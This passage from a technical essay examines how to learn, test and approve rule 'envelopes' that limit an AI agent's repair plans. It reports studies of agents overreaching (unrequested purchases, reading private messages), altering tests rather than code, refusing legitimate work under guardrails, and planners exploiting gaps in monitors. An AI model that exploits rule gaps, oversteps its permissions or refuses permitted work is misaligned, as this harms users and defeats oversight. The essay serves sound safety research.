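Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 proposed repairs and find 900 acceptable and 100 unacceptable. The next table compares a learned envelope with one that admits every repair.

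| Envelope | Acceptable repairs admitted | Unacceptable repairs admitted | Agreement with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| admits everything | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |
| learned | 600 | 6 | 69.4% |

The learned envelope agrees with the reviewers less often than the other envelope does, but it is much safer. Of the repairs it allows, 1% are false permissions, compared with 10% for the other envelope. However, it blocks a third of the acceptable repairs, and 300 of its 394 blocks (76%) are wrong. A team needs to see both kinds of error to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

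*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) gives a real example of a misleading score. Its monitor learned limits from a coding agent's traces, such as how much a run may loop, and raised an alarm when a new run exceeded them. It scored 0.904 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. But the alarms were right only 1.02 times as often as random alarms, which implies that about 84% of the runs failed. A monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have scored about 0.91. With a threshold strict enough to avoid all false alarms, the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures.

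### What a clean test supports

If a share p of repairs are false permissions, a sample of n independent repairs contains none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. If reviewers accept all 300 admitted repairs in a sample, the team can claim with 95% confidence that under 1% of admitted repairs are false permissions. One false permission among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

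| Cases without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first two rows correspond to a result in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), where two monitors working together stopped all six of an agent's unsafe requests and none of its 28 safe ones. Even if these requests had been drawn at random from real use, the monitors could still miss up to 39% of unsafe requests and block up to 10% of safe ones.

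The bound assumes the tested repairs are independent draws from the repairs that will occur. Suppose the team causes ten types of failure and collects 30 repairs for each. One gap in the rules may affect all 30 repairs of a type or none of them, so in the worst case the 300 repairs count as only ten observations, and the bound is 26%. Adding a new type of failure is therefore usually more useful than adding repairs for a type already in the test. The bound doesn't cover failures nobody has thought of, because they can't be included in the test.

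Reviewers also have to notice the bad repairs. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If the reviewers in this test were equally inattentive, 300 accepted repairs would support only an upper limit of about 7% on the rate of bad repairs. A team can estimate its reviewers' attention by slipping in repairs it knows are bad.

### How a planner finds the gaps

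The team also has to sample from the repairs the planner chooses, rather than from all the candidates it considers, because the planner doesn't choose at random. Suppose 1% of the candidates are unacceptable but pass the envelope. Planners favor repairs that take less work, and forbidden repairs often take less work because they skip a backup or a test. The planner may therefore choose an unacceptable repair more than 1% of the time.

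In the worst case, the planner ranks every wrongly admitted repair above every acceptable one. If it searches 200 independent candidates, each with a 1% chance of being wrongly admitted, it picks an acceptable repair only when none of the 200 is wrongly admitted. This happens with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the planner picks a bad repair about 87% of the time. The table gives this risk for other error rates and search lengths.

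| Share wrongly admitted | 10 candidates | 200 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

Real planners should usually do better than this, because some forbidden repairs are expensive and many candidates are near-copies of each other. If the 200 candidates form 20 groups of ten, and the repairs in each group are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, the risk at an error rate of 1% falls from 87% to 18%.

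Still, a single gap in the learned rules can lead to a bad repair if the planner prefers the plan that the gap allows. In the earlier example of an urgent fix, the envelope came to allow DN, a deployment with neither a test nor a sign-off. A planner that minimizes the number of steps will choose DN whenever it finds it, even among thousands of candidates.

To keep the risk below 1% with 200 candidates, no more than about one candidate in 20,000 may be a false permission. Confirming that rate on random candidates would take about 60,000 cases with no false permissions. Testing the repairs that the planner selects, as in the second step of the procedure above, takes far fewer cases. A sample of 300 selected repairs with no false permissions supports a rate under 1% for the repairs the agent will run, whatever the rate among all candidates. The result applies only to the planner tested, so a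 version that searches ten times as many candidates or assigns different costs to the steps needs a new test.

A team can also use search to find errors before the measured test. In *Adversarial Specification Mining*, Kang and Lo (2021) built DICE, a tool that mines LTL rules from a Java program's test runs, searches for more runs that break those rules, and learns again with the new runs included. A legitimate run that breaks a rule shows that the rule is too strict, so this search looks for false blocks. Kang and Lo compared the resulting models with correct models of 11 classes. The next table shows the average errors.

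| Tool | Incorrect sequences among those the model allows | Correct sequences that the model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | 12% | 12% |
| earlier miner (DSM) | 23% | 33% |

DICE made fewer errors of both kinds on average, but its model of one common class, ArrayList, had error rates of about 70% for both. When Kang and Lo replaced the targeted search with an ordinary test generator, the average score fell by only about 3.7%, so most of the benefit probably came from more varied runs.

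Counterexamples are easier to find for Java programs than for an agent's plans, because running a program shows whether an unusual sequence of calls works, while a reviewer has to judge each unusual repair. The team also can't count repairs found by a targeted search towards the 300, because they aren't a random sample of the repairs that will occur.

### False alarms from mined rules

Researchers have tested mined rules on ordinary programs for much longer than on agents' plans, and the results are discouraging. Legunsen and colleagues collected 182 rules that people had written from the documentation of Java's standard library and 17 that a miner had inferred from recorded runs. They checked both sets while running the tests of 200 open-source projects. They inspected 652 violations of the hand-written rules and a random sample of 200 violations of the mined ones, and counted a violation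 as a false alarm if it didn't point to a bug in the code.

Of the alarms from hand-written rules, 82.8% were false. For mined rules the figure was 97.9%, with only four real bugs among 190 violations. These figures leave out a few violations that the reviewers found too hard to judge. The researchers had already cut the mined rules from 223 to 17, dropping the rest for problems such as being too large to understand or imposing an order on unrelated calls.

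Some of the causes resemble those in the release example. One hand-written rule requires a program to check whether a collection has another element before fetching one. Of the 154 violations of this rule that the reviewers could judge, 150 were false alarms. Many programs had made sure in another way, such as by checking the collection's size. An envelope has the same flaw if it requires a test before deployment when a sign-off would be enough. A mined version of the rule also forbade checking twice in a row, much as a mined rule might prevent an agent from repeating an unreliable test.

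Later work suggests that the problem isn't limited to one set of projects. In *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues tested hand-written rules on 18 other projects and found that 86.0% of 742 violations were false alarms. False-alarm rates vary with the language and the source of the rules. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (2025) reports that 42.9% of 240 inspected violations were false alarms. *Automated Test Generation from Program Documentation Encoded in Code Comments* (2025) reports 62 false alarms among 107 violations of rules derived from Java documentation comments.

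One exception is Pradel and Gross (2012), who found 54 real problems in ten programs without any false alarms. They mined rules from passing tests and then checked only failing tests against them. An envelope can't use this filter because it has to be applied before a repair runs, when no one knows whether the repair will fail.

These rates may overstate the trouble an envelope would cause. The 200 Java projects were popular and their tests passed, so they probably contained few real bugs, and even decent rules were likely to produce a high share of false alarms. The rates also measure the share of alarms that were wrong, not the share of acceptable behaviour that the rules would stop. A more serious limitation is that the reviewers inspected only violations, so these studies provide no evidence about false permissions. Runs that broke no rule may have contained errors too.

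The tool in Gabel and Su's *Testing Mined Specifications* (2012) automatically discards coincidental rules. Given a mined rule "a before b", it changes the program to delay a until after b, then runs the program's tests. If the tests still pass, the program doesn't need the rule. Of 7,848 rules mined from ten programs, the tool discarded 4,303 (55%) as unnecessary and judged 737 likely to be true. It couldn't properly test the rest, because it found no way to break the rule or the program crashed too early. Gabel and Su read the code for a random sample of 25 discarded rules and found no mistakes, but a clean sample of that size still allows an error rate of up to 11%, in which case nearly 500 of the discarded rules would be true.

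A team could try this on a copy of its own system. Notifying the owners before deploying would cause no technical problems, so the tool would correctly discard "D before N". But a migration without a backup usually causes no technical problems either, so the tool would also discard "B before M", one of the reviewer's real rules. The method can identify only rules the software needs to work.

Rules learned from one agent may also work badly for another. In Zhang (2026), *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, temporal rules mined from one model's runs caught 69% of unsafe runs on that model and between 6% and 75% on seven others. The rate of false blocks can vary as much. According to *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), a list of permitted actions learned from one model's clean runs stopped 50–90% of harmless runs by two other models. A team that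 replaces the language model behind its agent should therefore repeat the test, even if the task and the rules stay the same.

### Asking about plans on which the rules disagree

When a test reveals errors, the team needs more decisions from the reviewer, and some questions are much more useful than others. In the release example, four rules are consistent with all the approved plans. To explain the two rejections as well, a set of rules must include "B before M" and at least one of "T before D" and "T before N", while "D before N" is optional. This gives six sets, but two of them allow the same plans, because "T before N" follows from "T before D" and "D before N". The next table shows which of three new plans each of the five distinct sets would allow.

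| Rules in addition to "B before M" | BMN | BMDTN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|
| T before D | admits | blocks | admits |
| T before N | blocks | admits | admits |
| T before D, T before N | blocks | blocks | admits |
| T before N, D before N | blocks | admits | blocks |
| T before D, D before N | blocks | blocks | blocks |

If the learner submits BMN and the reviewer approves it, the only set left is the first, which contains the reviewer's two real ordering rules. If the reviewer rejects BMN, four sets are left, and the reviewer's decisions on BMDTN and TN are enough to tell them apart. The learner therefore needs at most three decisions from the reviewer.

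In the 1970s, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced the term "version space" for all the hypotheses that still fit the evidence. An envelope can use the whole version space rather than a single hypothesis. If every remaining set of rules admits a repair, the repair runs. If every set blocks it, the agent looks for another repair. If some sets admit it and others block it, the agent escalates, and the reviewer's answer rules out at least one set. At the start, all five sets admit 10 of the 120 possible orders of the five actions, and all five block 80. The other 30 are admitted by some sets and blocked by others. Once the reviewer has approved BMN, the one remaining set admits 30 orders and blocks 90.

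This is as safe as elimination, because the set that elimination would produce is one of the five. The gain comes from the rejected plans, which give the agent reason to drop the 80 orders without consulting the reviewer.

In the 1980s, Dana Angluin gave the name "membership query" to a question about whether a particular example belongs to the set being learned. Active learning is the broader term for methods in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about. Ideally, each question splits the version space in half, so 20 questions could distinguish about a million sets of rules. Twenty candidate rules give at most that many sets, for which the earlier bound required 338 random approvals. In practice, there may be no plan that splits the sets evenly, because a plan that breaks one rule often breaks several others.

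BMN may be the better first question, even though BMDTN splits the sets more evenly. If all five sets are equally likely, starting with BMDTN takes 2.4 questions on average and starting with BMN takes 2.6. But the agent may well need BMN as a repair, and most reviewers would approve stopping after a failed migration, which would leave only one possible set. BMDTN deploys the software before testing it, so a reviewer may wonder why anyone is asking about it.

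Each query also has to include the conditions under which the plan would run. Suppose a reviewer is asked about BMN at 10 a.m. and rejects it because it migrates the database in working hours. None of the five sets has a rule about time, so the learner will attribute the rejection to an ordering rule. It will then discard the only set with the right ordering rules and keep the four wrong ones. Asking the reviewer for a reason along with the decision would expose the misunderstanding.

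If the learner queries the reviewer only about plans on which the sets disagree, it may never learn the rule about working hours. All five sets admit the ordinary release BMTDN at any hour, so the learner would not query the reviewer about running it at 10 a.m. The blind test could reveal the omission if one of its simulated failures delays a night-time release until the morning.

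## Approving, enforcing and revising learned rules

After the rules pass a test, the reviewer has to approve them. This approval means little if the reviewer can't tell what a formal rule allows, and people often couldn't in the few experiments on this question.

### How well people read formal rules

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check rules for a simple game of capture the flag. The blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who don't move. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a rule for the blue team's plans, and decided whether every plan that follows the rule wins, no plan can follow it, or some plan that follows it loses, which corresponds to a false permission. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can also express numerical limits.

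Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing among the three answers. Calling every rule valid would have scored about 50%, because half of the rules in the pool were valid. Most of the participants' answers were right for valid rules but wrong for rules that allow a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people found one winning plan and stopped looking. A reviewer with this habit would approve an envelope because it allows a good repair, without checking whether it also allows bad ones.

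Participants saw some rules as formulas, some translated into indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

An engineer who reviews rules for her own releases would probably do better than the experiment's participants, who were new to the game and for whom a wrong answer cost 67 cents. She knows the subject and has more to lose, and "B before M" is much shorter than the rules in the experiment, which had 17 to 49 symbols. But an envelope contains many such rules, and she has to judge what they allow together.

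In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people understand LTL itself. The project began when two of them heard a roboticist introduce LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They ran four rounds between 2020 and 2022, the first with 90 students, the second with 57 students, the third with 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and the fourth with 11 students who reasoned aloud. Participants translated between formulas and English in both directions, and from the second round on they also judged whether a given trace satisfies a formula.

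Most errors occurred when people translated English into formulas. This is fairly encouraging for learned rules, because the learner writes the formula and the reviewer only has to read it. But a reviewer who wants to correct a rule has to write a formula or rely on someone who can.

People commonly misread LTL operators such as "until". A team might write "no deployment until a test has run" as ¬D U T. The LTL operator requires the second event to happen, so this formula requires a test in every plan and blocks BMN, the repair for a failed migration. A reviewer who reads "until" in the everyday sense would expect BMN to pass.

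Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the trace judgments that Greenman and colleagues had collected. Accuracy was higher than in the capture-the-flag experiment, but these participants had training, chose between only two answers, and judged a single trace instead of every plan a rule allows. In both student groups, people again had more trouble recognizing traces that break a formula than traces that satisfy it.

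### What to show beside each rule

If people judge single traces better than whole rules, a reviewer should see example plans next to each rule. Siu and colleagues recommend this but haven't tested it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that displays example behaviours for a formula. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, found it useful for refining their own formulas about dangerous traffic situations.

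For the release agent, the display could look like this for three of the four rules that elimination produced:

| | B before M | T before D | D before N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved plans that support it | BMTDN, BTMDN | BMTDN, BTMDN, TDN | BMTDN, BTMDN, TDN |
| Rejected plans it explains | MTDN | BMDN | none |
| Nearby plans it blocks | MBTDN | BMDTN | BMTND, TN |
| Nearby plans it admits | BMTMDN | TDDN | TDNN |
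| Variables it ignores | time of day, whether the backup worked | time of day, whether the tests passed | time of day, whether the deployment worked |

A plan supports a rule here if it contains the second action. Each nearby plan differs from an approved plan by one added, removed or swapped step. The plans in the "admits" row satisfy all four rules.

The rule in the last column, "D before N", should make a reviewer suspicious. It has as much support as "T before D", but it explains no rejection, and it blocks TN, which is what an agent would do if the tests failed and it told the owners instead of deploying. A reviewer who sees TN in the "blocks" row can recognize the rule as a coincidence without knowing any logic.

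TDDN and BMTMDN repeat a risky step without a fresh test or backup, which the reviewer may or may not want. The reviewer is most likely to think of working hours when reading the row of ignored variables. If the log has no clock times, software can't list them in that row, so someone has to ask the reviewer an open question, such as what else could make an approved plan unacceptable.

Reviewing the rules one by one mainly reveals rules that are too strict, because a missing rule has no column in the table. To find false permissions, the reviewer also needs to see plans that the whole envelope admits, preferably under unusual conditions, such as BMTDN at 10 a.m. The reviewer should judge these plans before learning that the envelope admits them, as in the blind test.

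Siu and colleagues also suggest showing the reviewer several rules and asking which is right, instead of asking whether a single rule is right. The reviewer then can't call everything valid. For example, the reviewer could see "T before D" next to "T before N", along with BMN and BMDTN, the plans on which the two rules disagree.

Examples can't fully replace reading the rule. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), 27 people taught a robot to set a table, and it never set the table wrongly in the tests. But the formula the robot inferred didn't always match the true one. The median similarity between the two was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match, and the difference could matter in cases that weren't tested.

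### Approving in advance or one action at a time

Even reviewers who understand the rules may not use them to decide anything in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent. In August 2026, people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning that the user hadn't asked for them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

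One group approved or denied each of the 18 actions. For the second group, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand, so that 8 ran automatically and 10 went to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

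| | Approve each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The third group, who wrote their own rules, blocked the least overreach. Their difference from the first group remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but their difference from the second did not. The rules themselves caused few of the failures. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in the third group, only 15 ran under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when the agent asked. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they left most decisions until the agent asked and then mostly approved.

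Part of the high approval rate is a selection effect. People who had chosen "never" for a category received no prompts about it, so the people who were prompted were probably more lenient. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all overreach actions in the third group ran, even when the total includes those that a "never" rule blocked, compared with 40% in the first group.

Yan interprets the result as a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule. Broad categories probably contributed. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have been right. Fewer people might have chosen "ask" for a narrower rule, such as "pay only for items the user has named".

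Overreach is also not the same as a false permission. All 31 people asked in the third group allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have welcomed it. Other weaknesses of the study are that the accounts and money weren't real and that some participants joined in a later recruitment round that assigned everyone to the third group.

An approval envelope's constraints are narrower than these four rules, and its reviewer usually knows the system. The study still suggests a risk for envelopes that escalate often, because the reviewer makes the same decisions as before but with the impression that the rules have already dealt with the dangerous cases.

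### Three ways to enforce uncertain rules

In the release example, the five sets of rules that still fit the reviewer's decisions differ on 30 of the 120 possible orders of the five actions. The team has to decide how to handle those 30. At night, the reviewer would accept 20 of them and reject 10.

| Choice | Orders that run | Orders the checker stops | Orders it escalates | False permissions | False blocks |
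|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| allow only what every set admits | 10 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| forbid only what every set blocks | 40 | 80 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| escalate the disputed orders | 10 | 80 | 30 | depends on the reviewer | depends on the reviewer |

**Allowing only what is certainly safe** gives no false permissions as long as one of the five sets is correct, but it also blocks many sensible repairs. If a migration fails at 3 a.m., the agent can't run BMN, so the database stays half converted and the owners don't find out. Because stopping can also do damage, the team should have the reviewer approve a fallback in advance, such as "stop, leave the backup alone and tell the owners".

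**Forbidding only what is certainly unsafe** lets the agent make every acceptable repair, but it also allows BMDTN, which deploys the software before testing it. Because planners tend to find such gaps, the share of bad repairs that run may be well above 10 in 40. This choice makes sense where the agent can easily undo its actions, such as in a test environment.

Escalating repairs that fall in the gap between them takes the reviewer's time and makes the agent wait. The questions could end quickly, since approving BMN would settle them. But a wrong answer has lasting effects, because if a tired reviewer approves BMDTN, that eliminates the correct set. If reviewers approved unacceptable repairs as often as people in the third group of Yan's study approved overreach, about 7 of the 10 bad orders would run.

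A team can make this choice separately for each action. It could let the agent run tests unless a rule certainly forbids them, escalate doubtful deployments, and allow a restore or a deletion only if every set of rules permits it. This seems better than any single setting, because the harm from a false permission depends mostly on whether anyone can reverse the action.

None of the three choices makes up for the missing rule about working hours. If the log records the time, the checker could also escalate whenever an important variable has a value it never had in an approved plan. Someone has to choose these variables, because every run has at least one new value, such as its date.

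The checker also has to recognize what an action does. Yan tested this separately by having a language model sort 120 software tools by their consequences, using only their names, descriptions and input formats. In a simulation, a "never" rule based on these labels failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced the share of missed tools to 11%, but led to unnecessary prompts or blocks for 7% of the harmless tools. A rule against deleting backups is therefore reliable only if the checker correctly identifies the commands that delete them.

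### AutoSpec: automatic edits to expert rules

An approved envelope won't stay suitable forever, since the agent's tools and tasks change. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The commercial agents let users change their permissions over time, but most of the proposals neglect this.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, present a system that edits safety rules automatically as people label more of an agent's runs. It uses predicates, which are yes-or-no properties of a single action, such as whether it deletes files or makes a network call. AutoSpec works as follows:

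1. It starts with rules written by experts. Each rule is a combination of predicates, and a run counts as unsafe if any rule fires on any of its actions.
2. People label whole runs as safe or unsafe.
3. AutoSpec applies the current rules to the labelled runs and collects the counterexamples, which are safe runs that a rule flagged and unsafe runs that every rule missed.
4. It passes the counterexamples to a solver for inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from examples. The solver looks for the smallest combination of predicates that is true of all the missed unsafe runs and none of the wrongly flagged safe ones.
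5. It turns these predicates into possible edits to the rules.
6. It scores each edited set of rules on the labelled runs and keeps the best one if it improves on the current rules. It then returns to step 3, until the score is high enough, no edit helps or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

In the paper's example, the expert rule flags every network call. Nine of the false alarms come from package managers, programs that download software, so AutoSpec adds an exception for them. The rule also misses a script that steals credentials and sends them out in a way the network predicate doesn't detect, so AutoSpec adds a second rule that flags an action if it reads credentials and contacts an outside host.

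It has four kinds of edit. The rules describe what to block, so an edit that makes a rule fire less often gives the agent more freedom.

| Edit | Change to the rules | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| AddConjunct | block only if a further predicate is true | more freedom |
| AddException | don't block if a certain predicate is true | more freedom |
| AddDisjunct | add another rule for blocking | less freedom |
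| Relax | drop one of the conditions for blocking | less freedom |

"Relax" is a misleading name from a reviewer's point of view, since it relaxes the conditions for blocking and so makes the limits stricter.

The score in step 6 is mainly F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of unsafe runs the rules catch, FP is the number of false alarms and FN is the number of unsafe runs the rules miss. A missed unsafe run lowers the score about as much as a false alarm. Suppose the rules catch all 48 unsafe runs and raise four false alarms, for an F1 of 0.960. An exception that removes two of the false alarms but lets one unsafe run through raises F1 to 0.969, so AutoSpec would rank the new rules higher. If that unsafe run deletes a database, a reviewer might well prefer the old rules.

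The rules also can't express order directly, because a rule's predicates must all be true of the same action. To require a backup before any migration, a developer would have to write a predicate such as "no backup exists yet". Ma and colleagues leave temporal logic to future work. As they define it, the new rule wouldn't fire even in their own example, because the script reads the credentials in one step and contacts the outside host in another.

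### Checking the AutoSpec results

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 runs of agents that execute code and 100 runs of simulated household robots.

| Runs | Rules | False alarms | Unsafe runs missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code | expert | 31 | 1 | 0.698 |
| code | AutoSpec | 2 | 0 | 0.980 |
| robots | expert | 0 | 35 | 0.493 |
| robots | AutoSpec | 4 | 3 | 0.933 |

The expert rules for code flagged too much, and those for robots flagged too little. AutoSpec seems to have corrected both problems within five rounds. According to the paper, the figures come from runs that AutoSpec didn't learn from, but the numbers don't fit that. On the robot runs, AutoSpec missed three unsafe runs and caught 94.2%, which implies 52 unsafe runs in total. The full set of 100 robot runs contains 52 unsafe ones, so the test must have included the runs AutoSpec learned from.

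The two rows of code results can't describe the same test, because the figures for the expert rules imply 38 unsafe runs and those for AutoSpec imply 48. Both of AutoSpec's F1 scores also match those the paper reports for the data AutoSpec learned from. It seems safest to read the table as evidence of how well AutoSpec fits known runs.

In a separate experiment, AutoSpec learned rules from 70% of the tasks and was tested on the held-out 30%. F1 fell only from 0.973 to 0.957 on the code tasks and from 0.889 to 0.842 on the robot tasks. On the held-out tasks, the rules missed about one in twelve unsafe code runs and one in nine unsafe robot runs, which would be false permissions in an envelope.

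Even these figures are probably optimistic for unfamiliar situations, because the researchers split the tasks at random. The unsafe code runs cover 25 kinds of risk, with up to four runs of each kind, so most kinds probably appeared on both sides of the split. Holding out whole kinds of risk would have made the test harder and more informative for repairs.

The safe code runs were also unusually easy to classify. A language model was told to write runs that resembled the risky operations without triggering the security predicates, and AutoSpec's rules consist of such predicates. The instructions can't have worked perfectly, since the expert rules still raised 31 false alarms. But ordinary work that deletes files or contacts a server would probably cause more.

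Ma and colleagues also asked ten people with experience of machine-learning systems to compare AutoSpec's rules with a language model's explanations of its own safety decisions. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the rules 4.97 for interpretability and the explanations 3.45. The scores were 4.83 and 2.73 for ease of modification, and 4.80 and 2.77 for trust.

The participants saw the correct label for each run before rating the two methods, and nobody tested whether they could predict what a rule would do with a new run. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people also preferred one format without being any more accurate with it. The ratings are good evidence that engineers would rather maintain rules than prompts, but not that they would notice a bad rule.

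### Rules learned from failures

AutoSpec needs examples of both safe and unsafe runs. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) learns from failures alone. Dai and Wang analysed 461 recorded runs in which a coding agent behaved abnormally, and condensed them into 15 guardrails. Each guardrail specifies the stage of work and the conditions in which it applies, what the agent must not do, what it should do instead, and when an exception holds. For example, if a test exposes a bug, the agent must fix the code rather than the test, unless the task is to correct the test.

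They tested the guardrails on 100 other tasks, each containing a trap, such as an unsafe request or a command that doesn't exist. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from an earlier generation. It attempted each task three times with the guardrails and three times without them.

| Share of 300 runs | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
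| correct response to the trap | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| all legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| unnecessary refusal of legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| everything done correctly | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The guardrails carried over to new tasks. No task appeared in both parts of the split, which makes it stricter than a random split of runs. But the new tasks came from the same collection and had the same kinds of trap. The three reviewers could also see which runs had guardrails, which may have influenced their judgments.

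In nearly a fifth of the guarded runs, the agent refused or abandoned work it could safely have done. One likely reason is that a learner that sees only failures has little evidence about where a prohibition should end. The guardrails are only advice in the agent's instructions, so the agent can ignore them. It still behaved abnormally in more than a quarter of runs. A checker could strictly enforce some guardrails, but "avoid unrelated cleanup" would first need a definition that a machine can apply.

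A language model that writes guardrails may respond to failures that never happened. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five language models records of a simple board game and let them choose guardrails from a menu. One guardrail blocked violations of a "special rule", but every recorded move in the main test was legal, so the right response was to leave that guardrail off.

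When the records contained nothing unusual, the models never switched it on in 60 runs. When some games happened to include repeated moves to the same square, they switched it on in 15 of 60 runs and explained that the repetition probably broke a rule. Eleven of those 15 came from one model, so the rate is weak evidence about models in general. Patterns that don't resemble a familiar game rule, such as moves that stay in one column, had no such effect in 180 runs.

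Wang and colleagues found two simple remedies for invented failures. The original instructions told the model it was looking at failing games. Replacing these with neutral instructions reduced the number of invented failures from 15 to 0, and so did adding a sentence stating that the list of rules was complete. Only the first remedy is available to someone learning a reviewer's unstated rules, because their list is incomplete by assumption.

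Invented guardrails also tend to accumulate. In another experiment, the models could add guardrails over four rounds but never remove any, and the system accepted each addition that didn't make the results worse. Even with neutral instructions, the invented guardrail was present in 1 of 60 cases after the first round and in 11 after the fourth. When the system accepted a guardrail only if it prevented a confirmed failure, it always accepted the two useful guardrails and never the invented one.

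Requiring a confirmed failure for each rule conflicts with the precaution of forbidding actions that no approved plan contains, such as a restore. Both policies can apply if the record gives the reason for each rule, because reviewers can then ask for evidence only when a rule was proposed to fix a failure.

### Approving changes to the rules

Each automatic edit produces an envelope that the reviewer hasn't approved. The simplest policy is to treat every edit as a proposal and keep the old rules in force until the reviewer accepts it. Otherwise, a series of small changes could turn the approved envelope into something the reviewer would have refused. Mistakes in the labels can also carry over into automatic edits. If someone labels an unsafe run as safe, AutoSpec counts the rule's alarm on that run as false and may add an exception that makes the mistake permanent.

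Approval may be a weak check on learned rules. If people often misjudge formal rules, and approve more readily the more often they are asked, a reviewer who faces a stream of proposed edits could end up accepting them all. But the number of edits needn't be large. AutoSpec kept at most five rounds of edits for each type of agent, few enough to review carefully.

Delay is a more serious objection. If an agent has just deleted the wrong files, a rule against doing so again shouldn't take days to come into force. This is a good reason to treat edits that tighten the limits differently from those that loosen them.

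An edit that only tightens the limits can't allow a repair that the old limits would have blocked, so it seems reasonable to apply it immediately and tell the reviewer afterwards. However, the tighter limits might block the fallback plan, or they might block a good repair and lead the planner to choose a bad one that the old limits already allowed. The system should therefore check that the fallback plan still passes before it applies the edit.

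An edit that loosens the limits should wait for approval. Until then the agent can escalate, so waiting usually slows the work but doesn't create a new danger. Software can often check whether an edit loosens the limits. If R is the old set of rules and R′ the new one, a solver can search for a plan that satisfies R′ but breaks R. If no such plan exists, the edit doesn't loosen anything. Otherwise the solver returns one for the reviewer, who can judge a concrete plan more easily than a changed formula.

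Approving one repair can also loosen the rules more than the reviewer realizes. Once the reviewer approves BMN, the envelope from elimination allows 30 orders of the five actions instead of 10. It also allows plans such as N, in which the agent only notifies the owners. Here the wider envelope matches the reviewer's real rules about order, but the system asked the reviewer only about BMN. The system should let the reviewer approve BMN for this occasion only. Before it changes the rules, it should also show them some of the other plans that the change would allow.

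AutoSpec sometimes combines an edit that loosens a rule with others that tighten the limits, and evaluates them together. The whole package then needs approval, unless the system can separate the tightening edits and apply them first. Removing an invented guardrail also loosens the limits. If tighter rules take effect immediately and looser ones have to wait for a reviewer, restrictions will build up unless someone regularly reviews those that have never prevented a confirmed failure and decides which to keep.
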